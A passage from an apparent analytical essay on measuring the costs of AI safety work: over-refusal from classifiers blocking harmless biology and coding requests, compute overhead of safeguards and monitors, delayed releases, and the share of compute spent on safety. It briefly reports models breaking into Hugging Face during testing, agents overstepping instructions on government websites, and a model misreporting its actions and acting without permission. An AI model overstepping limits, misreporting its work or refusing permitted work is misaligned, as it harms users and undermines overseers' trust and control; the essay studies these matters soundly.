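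Classifiers can affect coding as well. Anthropic later suspended access to both models, and Fable 5 returned with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor, the company behind the APEX tests, reported in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* that Fable 5 scored 54.8 percent on software engineering, roughly 10 points lower than in June. Mercor attributed the drop to the classifier, which sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. Opus scored 45.3 percent on its own, so the drop removed about half of Fable 5's lead. Scores on professional-services tasks barely changed.

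### Later reductions

Anthropic chose to accept many false refusals in biology rather than delay Fable 5. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), the company launched with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In the terms Leike used for the alignment tax, Anthropic avoided a longer time to deployment by giving some customers a worse product. That was a reasonable exchange for programmers, who got Fable 5 sooner, but biologists got little from the earlier launch.

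The August update retrained the classifier and reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in Anthropic's testing. This mainly helped students, clinicians and people asking everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still sent to a fallback model, by then the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. The percentage doesn't show how many fallbacks users had before the update. An 85 percent cut could take a user from 100 fallbacks to 15, or from 20 to 3.

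In August, Anthropic applied the 85 percent figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September *Made with Fable 5.1*, published when the model was released, applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The same announcement says in one place that the new cybersecurity safeguards block 60 percent fewer false positives, and in another that they make around 60 percent fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Interventions include correct blocks, so the two percentages need not match. They would be close if nearly all the interventions had been mistakes, as in the base-rate example, but Anthropic did not say so.

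Part of the cybersecurity improvement came from a policy change. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards had blocked. Permitting a task removes the blocks on it even if the classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders. Allowing this task may well be sensible, since finding flaws helps the people who fix them, but readers could easily mistake the 60 percent figure for a purely technical gain.

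A company's count of false positives can leave out harmless requests, depending on how it defines the term. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Anthropic does intend to block much professional virology, so when a vaccine researcher's legitimate question is sent to Opus, a weaker model, it doesn't count as a false positive, even though the researcher has lost the use of the better model for a harmless request. Under this definition, a company could bring its false positives close to zero by declaring a whole field off limits.

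### Refusal rates in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's cards give a false refusal rate, labeled the "over-refusal rate", which is the share of a fixed set of test prompts that the model declined to engage with. The prompts are on sensitive subjects but appropriate to answer, and they cover 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy in seven languages.

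In June, Anthropic reported rates of 0.01 percent for Fable 5 through the API and 0.49 percent on claude.ai, its consumer website. On the website, the model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety rules.

| Result | What the testers or Anthropic counted | Out of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | Refusals | Sensitive but harmless test prompts, through the API |
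| 0.49% | Refusals | Sensitive but harmless test prompts, on claude.ai |
| Under 5% | Sessions in which safeguards triggered | All sessions |
| About 8% | Tasks that fell back to Opus 4.8 | Artificial Analysis's index |
| 36% | Blocked questions | Exam questions in eight subjects |
| 100% | Blocked questions | High-school biology questions |

The June card's refusal rates were low even though Anthropic ran the test with Fable 5's classifiers on. The test prompts concern subjects such as violence, self-harm and illegal drugs, and probably include little of the ordinary biology that set off the new classifiers. Anthropic may also have counted a prompt as answered when the answer came from Opus 4.8. Someone who read only the card's refusal rates would not have expected the complaints that followed the launch.

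The September card reports that Fable 5.1 refused 0 percent of harmless requests through the API and 0.34 percent on claude.ai. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the figures cover only the model's own refusals and not the effect of the classifiers. The same card lists Fable 5 at 0.59 percent on claude.ai, up from 0.49 percent in June. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its tests. Fable 5.1 should therefore be compared with the September figure for Fable 5, which gives a reduction of 42 percent, rather than with the June figure, which would give 31 percent.

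A fall in refusals is easier to interpret alongside the model's results on harmful requests. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless prompts than Fable 5 and handled harmful ones about as well, with 99.53 percent of its responses to them judged harmless, compared with 99.54 percent for Fable 5. Through the API, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 0.01 percent to zero, but the share of harmless responses to harmful prompts also fell, from 96.94 to 94.67 percent. Reaching zero refusals isn't much of an achievement when the model also gave more harmful responses. Anthropic notes that its grading is deliberately strict and that many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

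A refusal rate could vary considerably with how strictly the grader defines "refusal", even if the model stays the same. In a separate test of political even-handedness, Fable 5 had a higher refusal rate than other recent Claude models, but Anthropic's staff found that most of the responses counted as refusals were not flat refusals. When asked for a one-sided essay, the model had often written a short outline followed by counterarguments.

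The refusal rates in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's own system cards are therefore not a fair basis for ranking the companies. A fair comparison would use the same prompts in the same languages, count partial answers and fallbacks the same way, and run the production classifiers for all the models or for none. Each company also has an incentive to pick prompts that its model handles well. When refusal rates are as close to zero as Anthropic's on the API, the prompts are so easy that they can't distinguish one good model from another.

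Samples of real work better reflect what a particular profession experiences. For the September card, Anthropic took cybersecurity traffic from two older Opus models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many of them each newer model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. The result depends on which sessions the language model classified as defensive, and the sample can't include defenders who had already stopped using Claude for such work.

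## Computing overhead, delay and lost sales

Every check on a request or an answer takes computation, whether or not it catches anything. Computing overhead expresses this as a percentage:

*computing overhead = computation used by safeguards ÷ computation needed to serve the same requests without them*

Computing overhead is the part of the alignment tax most like an ordinary expense. A company can measure it on its own machines, so most of the confusion is about which total to divide it by.

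### How Anthropic's overhead fell

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a calculation involving the model's parameters. A safeguard classifier that is itself a language model does similar calculations on the same text, so its cost depends largely on its size relative to the model it guards. Anthropic estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25 percent to the cost.

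*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported an overhead of 23.7 percent compared with the unguarded model. The researchers had already reduced this overhead by building the classifiers from Haiku instead of Sonnet. They also assumed that the classifier would store its work on the earlier part of a conversation instead of repeating it.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the system's successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first tried a single classifier that reads the request and the answer together, which used 50 percent more compute than the old pair. Next they put a smaller classifier in front of a larger one. The smaller one read everything, passed on about 10 percent of the traffic, and accounted for about 77 percent of the system's compute.

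The researchers then replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. For one open model, they calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. In a month-long trial, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of real traffic to the second check.

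Cunningham and colleagues give each system's cost relative to the old one. The last column below converts this to an overhead, assuming the old system added 23.7 percent.

| System | Cost relative to the old system | Approximate overhead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old pair of classifiers | 100% | 23.7% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150% | 35.6% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 6.6% |
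| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.8% |

The result is consistent with the computing overhead of roughly 1 percent reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic also found the new system harder to defeat, so the lower overhead did not come from weaker protection.

These figures are easy to misquote. The 3.5 percent is a share of the old safeguards' cost, and mistaking it for the overhead would overstate the cost about fourfold. The paper's headline reduction of 40 times is relative to the most expensive system in the table. Compared with the old pair, the reduction is about 29 times. The 1 percent applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. The same second check would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model.

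OpenAI's figure of about 20 percent, from *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, is the computation used by a new monitoring system as a share of the computation it monitors. Anthropic's old figure is similar in size but measures something else. Liu (2026) reports in *Slamming on the Brakes, OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* (in Chinese) that the system covers training and testing in which OpenAI's stronger models use tools, and that the percentage varies considerably between tasks. If that work were a tenth of OpenAI's computing, the monitoring would add about 2 percent to the total. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

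### From a percentage to dollars

Executives can do more with a dollar figure than with a percentage. *Data Insights*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If 40 percent of this, or $4 billion, went to serving customers, a 1 percent overhead would cost about $40 million a quarter, and a 23.7 percent overhead about $950 million.

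The 40 percent is an assumption. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion running its models and about $5 billion on research and training, so running models took roughly a quarter of the total. The essay *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* argues that this share is now closer to half, if not higher. The cost of the safeguards changes in proportion to the share.

| Share of spending that serves customers | Cost per quarter of a 1% overhead | Cost per quarter of a 23.7% overhead |
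| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | $25 million | $590 million |
| 40% | $40 million | $950 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $1.2 billion |

The table is also based on the assumptions that the safeguards check every request and that the spending figure excludes their cost. If the $4 billion already included a 23.7 percent overhead, the safeguards would account for about $770 million of it, because the percentage applies to spending without the safeguards, which would be less than $4 billion.

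Comparing the cost with revenue helps a reader judge whether it is large. According to the investor research site Sacra, Anthropic's revenue that quarter was 1.72 times its computing and infrastructure expense. That puts revenue at about $17 billion. On the 40 percent assumption, the old overhead would equal about 5.5 percent of revenue and the new one about 0.2 percent.

When chips are scarce, the computing bill can still understate the loss. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough computing power to meet demand, despite record spending. A company with no spare capacity can't buy more to cover a 1 percent overhead, so it has to turn away about 1 percent of its paying requests. For Anthropic, that could mean losing up to $170 million in sales a quarter instead of spending $40 million on computing. With an overhead of 23.7 percent, the same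 chips would serve 19 percent fewer requests.

### Waiting time

Safeguards can also delay customers, but the delay has little to do with how much the computing costs. According to Liu, OpenAI's monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, so it is unlikely to hold up each step until someone clears it. The system therefore probably adds little delay, even though it adds a lot of computation.

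*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a check that runs before each action by an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools. On a laptop, the median check took 67.6 milliseconds, and 95 percent of checks took 81.1 milliseconds or less. Classifying the action took roughly a millisecond or less, and most of the rest was spent starting a program and passing messages to it. An agent that took 1,000 actions would spend a little over a minute waiting for these checks.

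An earlier version of the paper gave an average of 1.03 microseconds for the classification alone. The researchers withdrew the figure because readers could not rerun the test, although they think it may well be accurate. A user's wait is about 65,000 times longer.

An average also hides the slowest cases when only some requests get a second check. In Anthropic's trial, 5.5 percent of requests did. If the second check delayed each of those answers by two seconds (an invented figure), the average delay would be 0.11 seconds, although most customers would wait no extra time and a few would wait two seconds. The median delay would be zero and the 95th percentile would be two seconds. If the company sent only 4.9 percent of requests to the second check, the 95th percentile would fall to zero, even though almost one request in twenty would still take two seconds longer.

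A company should report how many requests its safeguards delay and for how long. It should also break these figures down by type of customer, because delays probably cluster in the same subjects as false refusals.

### Delayed and cancelled releases

Delays to a whole product are harder to measure. Not all the time before a release counts toward Leike's time-to-deployment tax, because the company also has other work to do, such as building features, setting prices and preparing servers.

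Suppose safety testing and the other work needed for release both start when training ends. If safety testing takes eight weeks and the other work takes six, testing delays the release by two weeks. If the other work takes nine weeks, testing causes no delay, though it still costs money. To measure the delay rather than the length of testing, a company needs the date when the product was ready except for safety approval and the date when that approval came. It should record the first date as it happens, because in hindsight it's easy to believe that a late product was ready earlier than it was.

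The clearest recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. In late September, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). Jain told The Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

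Beaumont described the release as delayed and Zeff described it as scrapped. The difference affects the cost because scrapping a model wastes any work the company can't reuse, on top of the lost time. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), two and a half to seven weeks after an October launch would have taken place. If OpenAI had always planned GPT-6.2 for November, that model wasn't late, and customers just went some weeks without GPT-6.1.

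It is also debatable how much of this was a cost of safety. A business that delegates work to an agent wants to know what the agent did and to be asked before the agent uses outside services, so even a developer with no interest in catastrophic risk might have held the model back for the same faults.

Product delays caused by pauses in training are even harder to estimate. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks while it secured and tested its research systems. Models undergoing a security test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the level of cyber risk that the company classes as "critical". Constantin reported that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones went ahead, so the pause did not leave all its chips idle. Liu reported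 that Sam Altman, the chief executive, still expected the next model soon and said the pause would affect later releases. Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down.

OpenAI paused training in September after its agents went beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, called it the second halt in three months. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident of having additional safeguards. It gave no date, so nobody could have calculated the cost of the pause when it began.

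Companies can also blame safety for ordinary problems. Liu quotes online commenters who wondered whether other laboratories would use safety pauses to explain training runs that had gone badly. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

### What a month is worth

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Reporting a full month's revenue, about $3.3 billion, as the cost of a month's delay would overstate the loss, because OpenAI goes on selling its existing models during a delay and risks losing only revenue growth.

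Tripling in a year means growing by about 10 percent a month, so a month without growth would cost the company about $330 million that month. It would lose at least as much in each later month until it caught up. This estimate is probably too high for one late model, because it assumes that new models cause all the growth.

The estimate also depends on the period used to measure growth. Liu reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second. At that rate, a month's growth is worth about $125 million. A board should see the range, the growth rates behind it, and an assessment of whether a rival is likely to launch during the delay.

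### Sales that never happened

Lost sales are the hardest cost to verify because no transaction records them. A company can refuse a customer, forbid a use or limit a model to vetted organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5. The company may know how many people asked, but it has to guess how many would have bought.

Suppose a company turns away 50 organisations that each wanted a $2 million contract, and the sales department reports $100 million in lost sales. If only 30 percent of the organisations would have signed, lost sales are $30 million, and if serving them would have cost 40 percent of that, the lost profit is $18 million. Some of the 50 may have bought a less capable model from the company instead, which would reduce the loss further.

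Lost sales also depend on whether the company could have served the customers. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra had strained its capacity. A company in that position loses little by refusing a risky customer, since another is waiting to pay. OpenAI's monitoring could account for some of the lost subscriptions only if the chips used for monitoring could have served ChatGPT.

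Companies have reasons to exaggerate lost sales. A large figure helps a company argue against a new rule or claim credit for turning down money. Cancelled contracts and written orders are better evidence than a sales department's estimate, and the change in sales after a restriction ends is better still. Fable 5.1 permits searches for flaws in source code that Fable 5 blocked, so Anthropic could compare its sales to security firms before and after the change, although other improvements in the model would account for some of the difference.

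### Prevention, appraisal and failure costs

All the costs so far come from being careful. Manufacturers have long had a method for showing such costs alongside the costs of failure. The American engineer Armand Feigenbaum set out this method in the 1950s, dividing the cost of quality into prevention (avoiding defects), appraisal (looking for them) and failure. Accountants usually split failure into internal, for defects the company finds before a product ships, and external, for those that reach customers.

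The scheme transfers fairly easily to an AI company. The amounts below are invented, in millions of dollars.

| Cost | In a factory | In an AI company | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevention | Design reviews, staff training | Safety training, securing research systems | 10 | 25 |
| Appraisal | Inspection | Tests before release, monitoring | 20 | 30 |
| Internal failure | Scrap and repairs | Retraining or abandoning a model that fails its tests | 30 | 35 |
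| External failure | Recalls, warranty claims | Investigations, compensation, customers lost after an incident | 70 | 15 |
| Total | | | 130 | 105 |

Total costs fell by $25 million, but an executive who saw only the first two rows of the table would conclude that the cost of safety had risen from $30 million to $55 million. The cost of internal failures rose slightly, which is plausible when a company tests more and catches more problems before release.

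The scheme works best for frequent, modest failures, such as faulty radios. A company that has never had a catastrophe will record no cost for one, and its prevention spending may look wasteful until one happens. The table also covers only the company's own costs. Any money Hugging Face spent recovering from the attack by OpenAI's models would not appear in OpenAI's accounts unless OpenAI paid for it.

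Managers also have some freedom in choosing which row a cost goes in. OpenAI's August pause could count as prevention, because the company used it to secure its systems, or as external failure, because the attack on Hugging Face helped cause the pause. The loss on GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to classify. A factory that throws away a cracked casting records the loss as scrap, not as a cost of inspection. Whatever OpenAI lost on GPT-6.1 was likewise mostly the cost of building a model that failed its tests, and only the testing was a cost of safety work.

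## The share of resources that goes to safety

Few companies publish anything like a cost-of-quality table. Outsiders usually ask for a simpler figure, the safety share, which is the part of a company's budget, staff or computing power that goes to safety work:

*safety share = resources used for safety work ÷ all resources of the same kind*

The share of resources that goes to safety is an appealing measure because people can understand it without technical knowledge and use it to compare companies of very different sizes. It seems to show a company's priorities without revealing its secrets, and it is available long before anyone knows whether the work has succeeded. Governments use similar figures. For years NATO asked its members to spend 2 percent of their economic output on defence. A country could move closer to that target by paying larger military pensions, or because its economy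 shrank, even if its military grew no stronger.

For most measures of the alignment tax, lower is better. People who ask for the safety share usually want it to be high, because they take it as a sign of effort, but an executive may see it as an expense.

The share also depends heavily on which resource the company counts. Suppose a company's annual research budget is $10 billion, with $1 billion for 1,000 researchers and $9 billion for computing. If 150 of the researchers work on safety and use 6 percent of the computing power, safety gets 15 percent of the staff, 6 percent of the computing and 6.9 percent of the budget. The budget share is close to the computing share because computing makes up 90 percent of the budget. A company that wanted to look careful would report the staff share because it is the highest of the three.

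*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes headcount, the distribution of computing power and the split of spending between capital and labour as relatively easy for companies to track, but warns that no single metric is enough. Headcount will probably become less informative as AI agents take over more research, because a safety team could then lose half its staff and still do more work than before.

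### OpenAI's 20 percent and the call for a third

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It said that over the next four years it would give this work 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured.

This was a promise of much less than a fifth of OpenAI's total computing power, although many people understood it as a full fifth. The 20 percent applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company has grown quickly since. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year. If its computing power grew at that rate, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be about 7 percent of the total after one year and 2 percent after two. It was also unclear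 whether the team would have the full 20 percent in each of the four years or an average of 5 percent a year.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Outsiders could not check whether the team was getting the promised computing power while it existed, because OpenAI had published neither the amount it had secured nor the amount the team used. The overhead of about 20 percent that Constantin reported in August 2026 is for monitoring and is unrelated to this pledge.

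Also in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal Science. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety and governance, and noted that only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. That low share is a reasonable argument for spending more, but it can't show that the right share of spending is a third rather than a fifth or a half. Economic models such as Gan's can calculate a best allocation, but only from assumed levels of risk. The figure of a third is useful mostly because people can remember it and ask companies how far short of it they fall.

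### Anthropic's 6 percent

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in the week of July 13 to 20 went to safety work. The report also covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee its AI agents.

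Anthropic called this figure conservative. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, the company counted computing as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese article by the technology site ITHome, adds that the estimate leaves out computing power used by safeguard classifiers. Anthropic also warned, according to the same article, that safety research usually needs much less computation than training a leading model, so the share does not directly measure the company's overall effort.

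Leaving out dual-purpose work could change the safety share a lot. If such work took up 30 of every 100 units of research computing (an invented number), a reader could defend any share from 6 percent, counting none of it as safety, to 36 percent, counting all of it. Classifiers are harder to add back. Many of them run on customers' requests, so anyone who counts them as safety work should also include the computing that serves customers in the total.

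Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents shows that safety work can require little computing power. The ITHome article reports that software flags about 100,000 transcripts of the agents' work each week for further checks and passes roughly the 50 most urgent to people. The hours those people spend reading are safety work, but safety's share of computing power doesn't include them.

A single week is also a short sample, because computing use changes as training runs start and stop. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of computing a week and other research uses 94. If a large training run adds 50 units a week for a few weeks, the safety share falls from 6 percent to 4 percent, even though safety research still uses 6 units. Anthropic also said it would expect its numbers to shift if companies coordinated to slow the development of the most advanced AI, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei,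 had proposed a few days earlier.

No two of these percentages measure the same thing, so journalists cannot conclude from them that Anthropic is at less than a fifth of what Bengio and Hinton asked for, or that OpenAI once promised three times Anthropic's share.

| Figure | What counts as safety | Share of what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20%, OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | Research on controlling AI more capable than people | Computing power secured by July 2023, over four years |
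| One-third, Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | Safety and governance | AI R&D budgets |
| About 20%, OpenAI, August 2026 | Monitoring of models that use tools | The computation it monitors |
| About 6%, Anthropic, September 2026 | Safety research, without dual-purpose work or classifiers | Computing power for AI research in one week |

### The disputed 12 percent

Anthropic published a 12 percent figure alongside the 6 percent, and press accounts disagree about what it measures. According to KSL, the safety share rose to 12 percent "for research carried out by AI itself", and ITHome interprets the figure the same way. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research used about 12 percent of all the computing Anthropic devoted to AI research.

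If KSL is right, AI agents devote twice as large a share of their computing to safety as Anthropic's research does overall, which is mildly reassuring. But if EconoTimes is right, the 12 percent is the share of Anthropic's research that is automated, and it doesn't measure safety work at all.

KSL's reading is probably right. Two accounts gave it within a day of the announcement, and the ITHome article probably wasn't copied from Reuters, because it includes details of Anthropic's method that are missing from the Reuters story. EconoTimes published five weeks later, but its version isn't absurd. It mentions that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of computing available to AI research agents, and anyone setting such a limit would need to know how much the agents already use.

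A company can prevent this kind of confusion by stating both parts of the fraction. "Safety took 6 percent of research computing, and 12 percent for research done by AI" leaves unclear what the 12 percent is a share of. A clearer version is "Of every 100 units of computing that AI-run research used, 12 went to safety."

### A proposal to log and audit computing power

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for making such figures trustworthy. The plan is meant to let outsiders verify that a company has slowed its work on more capable AI, and it would also produce a figure for the share of resources that goes to safety. It has four steps.

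1. **Log.** The company records every job that runs on its chips, with the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, who ran the job and when. Research jobs carry their code and data. Monitoring jobs carry a pointer to the work they monitor, and the log for customers' requests notes whether the company later trains on them.
2. **Classify.** The company converts different chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent of Nvidia's H100. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not, and the company estimates how much of its hardware sat idle.
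3. **Disclose.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the resulting breakdown, its method and its estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of the projects it counted as non-capabilities work, perhaps 30 of them, with larger projects more likely to come up.
4. **Audit.** A third party verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen want the disclosure to appear where false statements carry penalties, such as in a company's financial reports. They expect executives and directors who might be liable for a false figure to check it themselves, even if nobody outside the company could check every line.

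The two researchers also posted the plan on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), includes illustrative breakdowns of a company's computing power before and after it shifts computing power away from capabilities research. The numbers are percentages of the company's total computing power.

| Use | Before | After |
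| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Serving customers, with the results later used for training | 2 | 1 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4 | 11 |
| Capabilities R&D | 64 | 19 |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

If all the non-capabilities research concerns safety, the company in the "before" column could report a safety share of 4 percent of its computing, 8 percent if it includes classifiers, or 5.9 percent if it counts only research. The 5.9 percent figure is the same kind of fraction as Anthropic's 6 percent.

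In the "after" column, safety research gets 37 percent of all research computing power, which would exceed the one-third proposed by Bengio and Hinton if their proposal had been about computing power. The share has grown more than sixfold, although the computing power for safety research has less than tripled, from 4 to 11. The rest of the increase comes from the cut in capabilities research.

Larsen and Dean write that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". They also argue that the basic procedure would fail against a company determined to cheat, but they think further measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means six points of the company's total computing power, it would be accurate enough for their purpose, because auditors could still distinguish a capabilities share of 66 percent from one of 20 percent. It would be useless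 for checking a reported safety share of 4 percent, because the true share could be anywhere from zero to 10 percent.

### What counts as capabilities work

The classification depends on what counts as capabilities work, which Dean and Larsen admit they can't define precisely. They include anything that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This is stricter than the rule KSL describes at Anthropic, which concerns work that helps both equally, so Anthropic's 6 percent might be lower under Dean and Larsen's rule. OpenAI's work on InstructGPT would count as capabilities work because it made the model more useful as well as better aligned.

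*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially. This should remain true when companies adjust or relabel their work to escape the restriction. And reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

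Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield reject that option because they want companies to be able to use their remaining computing power for safety, and because they think outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. So they exempt some activities, including what they call narrow safety activities and narrow product development. They suggest removing one or both of these exemptions if the exemptions cause too many disputes.

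They would also much rather count harmless work as capabilities work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. They are not very concerned with how the definition treats activities that need little computation.

These are sensible choices for a speed limit, but they make the definition a poor measure of safety effort. Counting doubtful cases as capabilities understates safety work, and so does measuring computation, because much good safety work needs little of it. The exemption for product development creates the opposite error. If a company used most of its non-capabilities computing to build a better shopping assistant, a reader who took all non-capabilities computing for safety research would overestimate the company's safety effort. A disclosure meant to show the safety share needs a separate line for safety.

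### Whether a higher share means more safety

The case for judging companies by their safety share rests on three premises:

1. The work a company labels as safety is safety work.
2. A company whose share is higher, or has risen, does more of this work.
3. More of this work makes the company's AI systems safer.

A company can easily raise its reported safety share by relabeling existing work. If it spends 6 of 100 units on safety and decides that a reliability project, which uses another 6, was also safety work, its share doubles to 12 percent without any change in the work. Many projects help with both reliability and safety, so a manager whose funding depends on the safety label can usually justify using it. Dean and Larsen list the misclassification of capabilities work among the attacks that worry them most, and they note that it can happen without explicit deception. Fixing a definition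 in advance and publishing sample projects would help, particularly if the company also had to recalculate earlier years whenever the definition changed.

Even with honest labels, a company can raise safety's share by cutting other work. If the company that spends 6 units on safety and 94 on other research halves the other research to 47, safety's share rises to 6 of 53, or 11 percent, with no added safety work. A growing company can also spend more on safety while its share falls. You estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing has risen about fourfold a year since 2023. At that pace, a company that kept its share at 6 percent would quadruple its safety computing in a year. A company whose share fell from 6 to 3 percent would still double it, but would probably face headlines about abandoning safety.

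The proportion of resources that goes to safety has some bearing on risk, because safety research has to keep up with capabilities. If capabilities research runs at half speed, safety researchers have longer to prepare for each advance. Gan's model includes this benefit, along with the drawback that the world spends longer exposed to the risks of each level of capability. The company that went from 6 to 11 percent may well have become safer, but any gain would have come from slowing capabilities research. A report that credits it to greater investment in safety research would mislead readers.

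The premise that more safety work brings more safety is the weakest of the three when the measure is computing power. Anthropic's newer classifiers are a good counterexample, because they are harder to defeat than its old ones and need less than a twentieth of the computing power. In Larsen and Dean's "before" column, the example company's classifiers use 4 percent of all its computing, which is about 19 percent of what serving customers takes. A similar improvement would lower that 4 percent to about 0.2 percent, and anyone who judged the company by the share of computing it devotes to safety would conclude that it had cut back on safety.

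Spending on safety can also rise without producing results. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because its success is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide their misbehaviour. More chips won't help a team that lacks good ideas or a way to tell whether its methods work.

A very low share can still be informative. Leike complained that the team at OpenAI had too few chips to run the experiments it wanted to. The share is therefore more useful to outsiders as a warning of neglect than as a score, and it is more useful still if the company also reports how much computing its safety teams requested and received. A team that asked for 5 units and got 5 is better off than one that asked for 20 and got 6, even though the first team's share is smaller.

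### How much an auditor could verify

People who favour measuring computing power can fairly reply to some of these objections that the alternatives are harder to check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling computing power "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity, and companies buy or rent them from suppliers that keep their own accounts, so an auditor can compare a company's logs with its invoices and power bills. Auditors have no comparable way to check how carefully researchers work or how seriously executives treat their warnings.

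This answer is stronger for total resources than for the share that goes to safety. Invoices can show how many chips a company has, but a chip uses about the same electricity whether it runs a safety or a capabilities experiment, so an auditor has to understand what the experiments were for to check the split. Even the total could be too low if a company can use chips that don't appear in its own records. Dean and Larsen call such external computing another serious loophole.

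Their random sample would help readers check the split. Suppose 10 percent of the computing power that a company labels as non-capabilities work actually goes to capabilities work. A sample of 30 projects, each chosen with probability proportional to its computing power, would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 percent of the time. If only 2 percent were mislabelled, a single sample would include one about 45 percent of the time, but a company that published a new sample every two weeks would very likely include one within a year. The check works only if readers can recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description of it.

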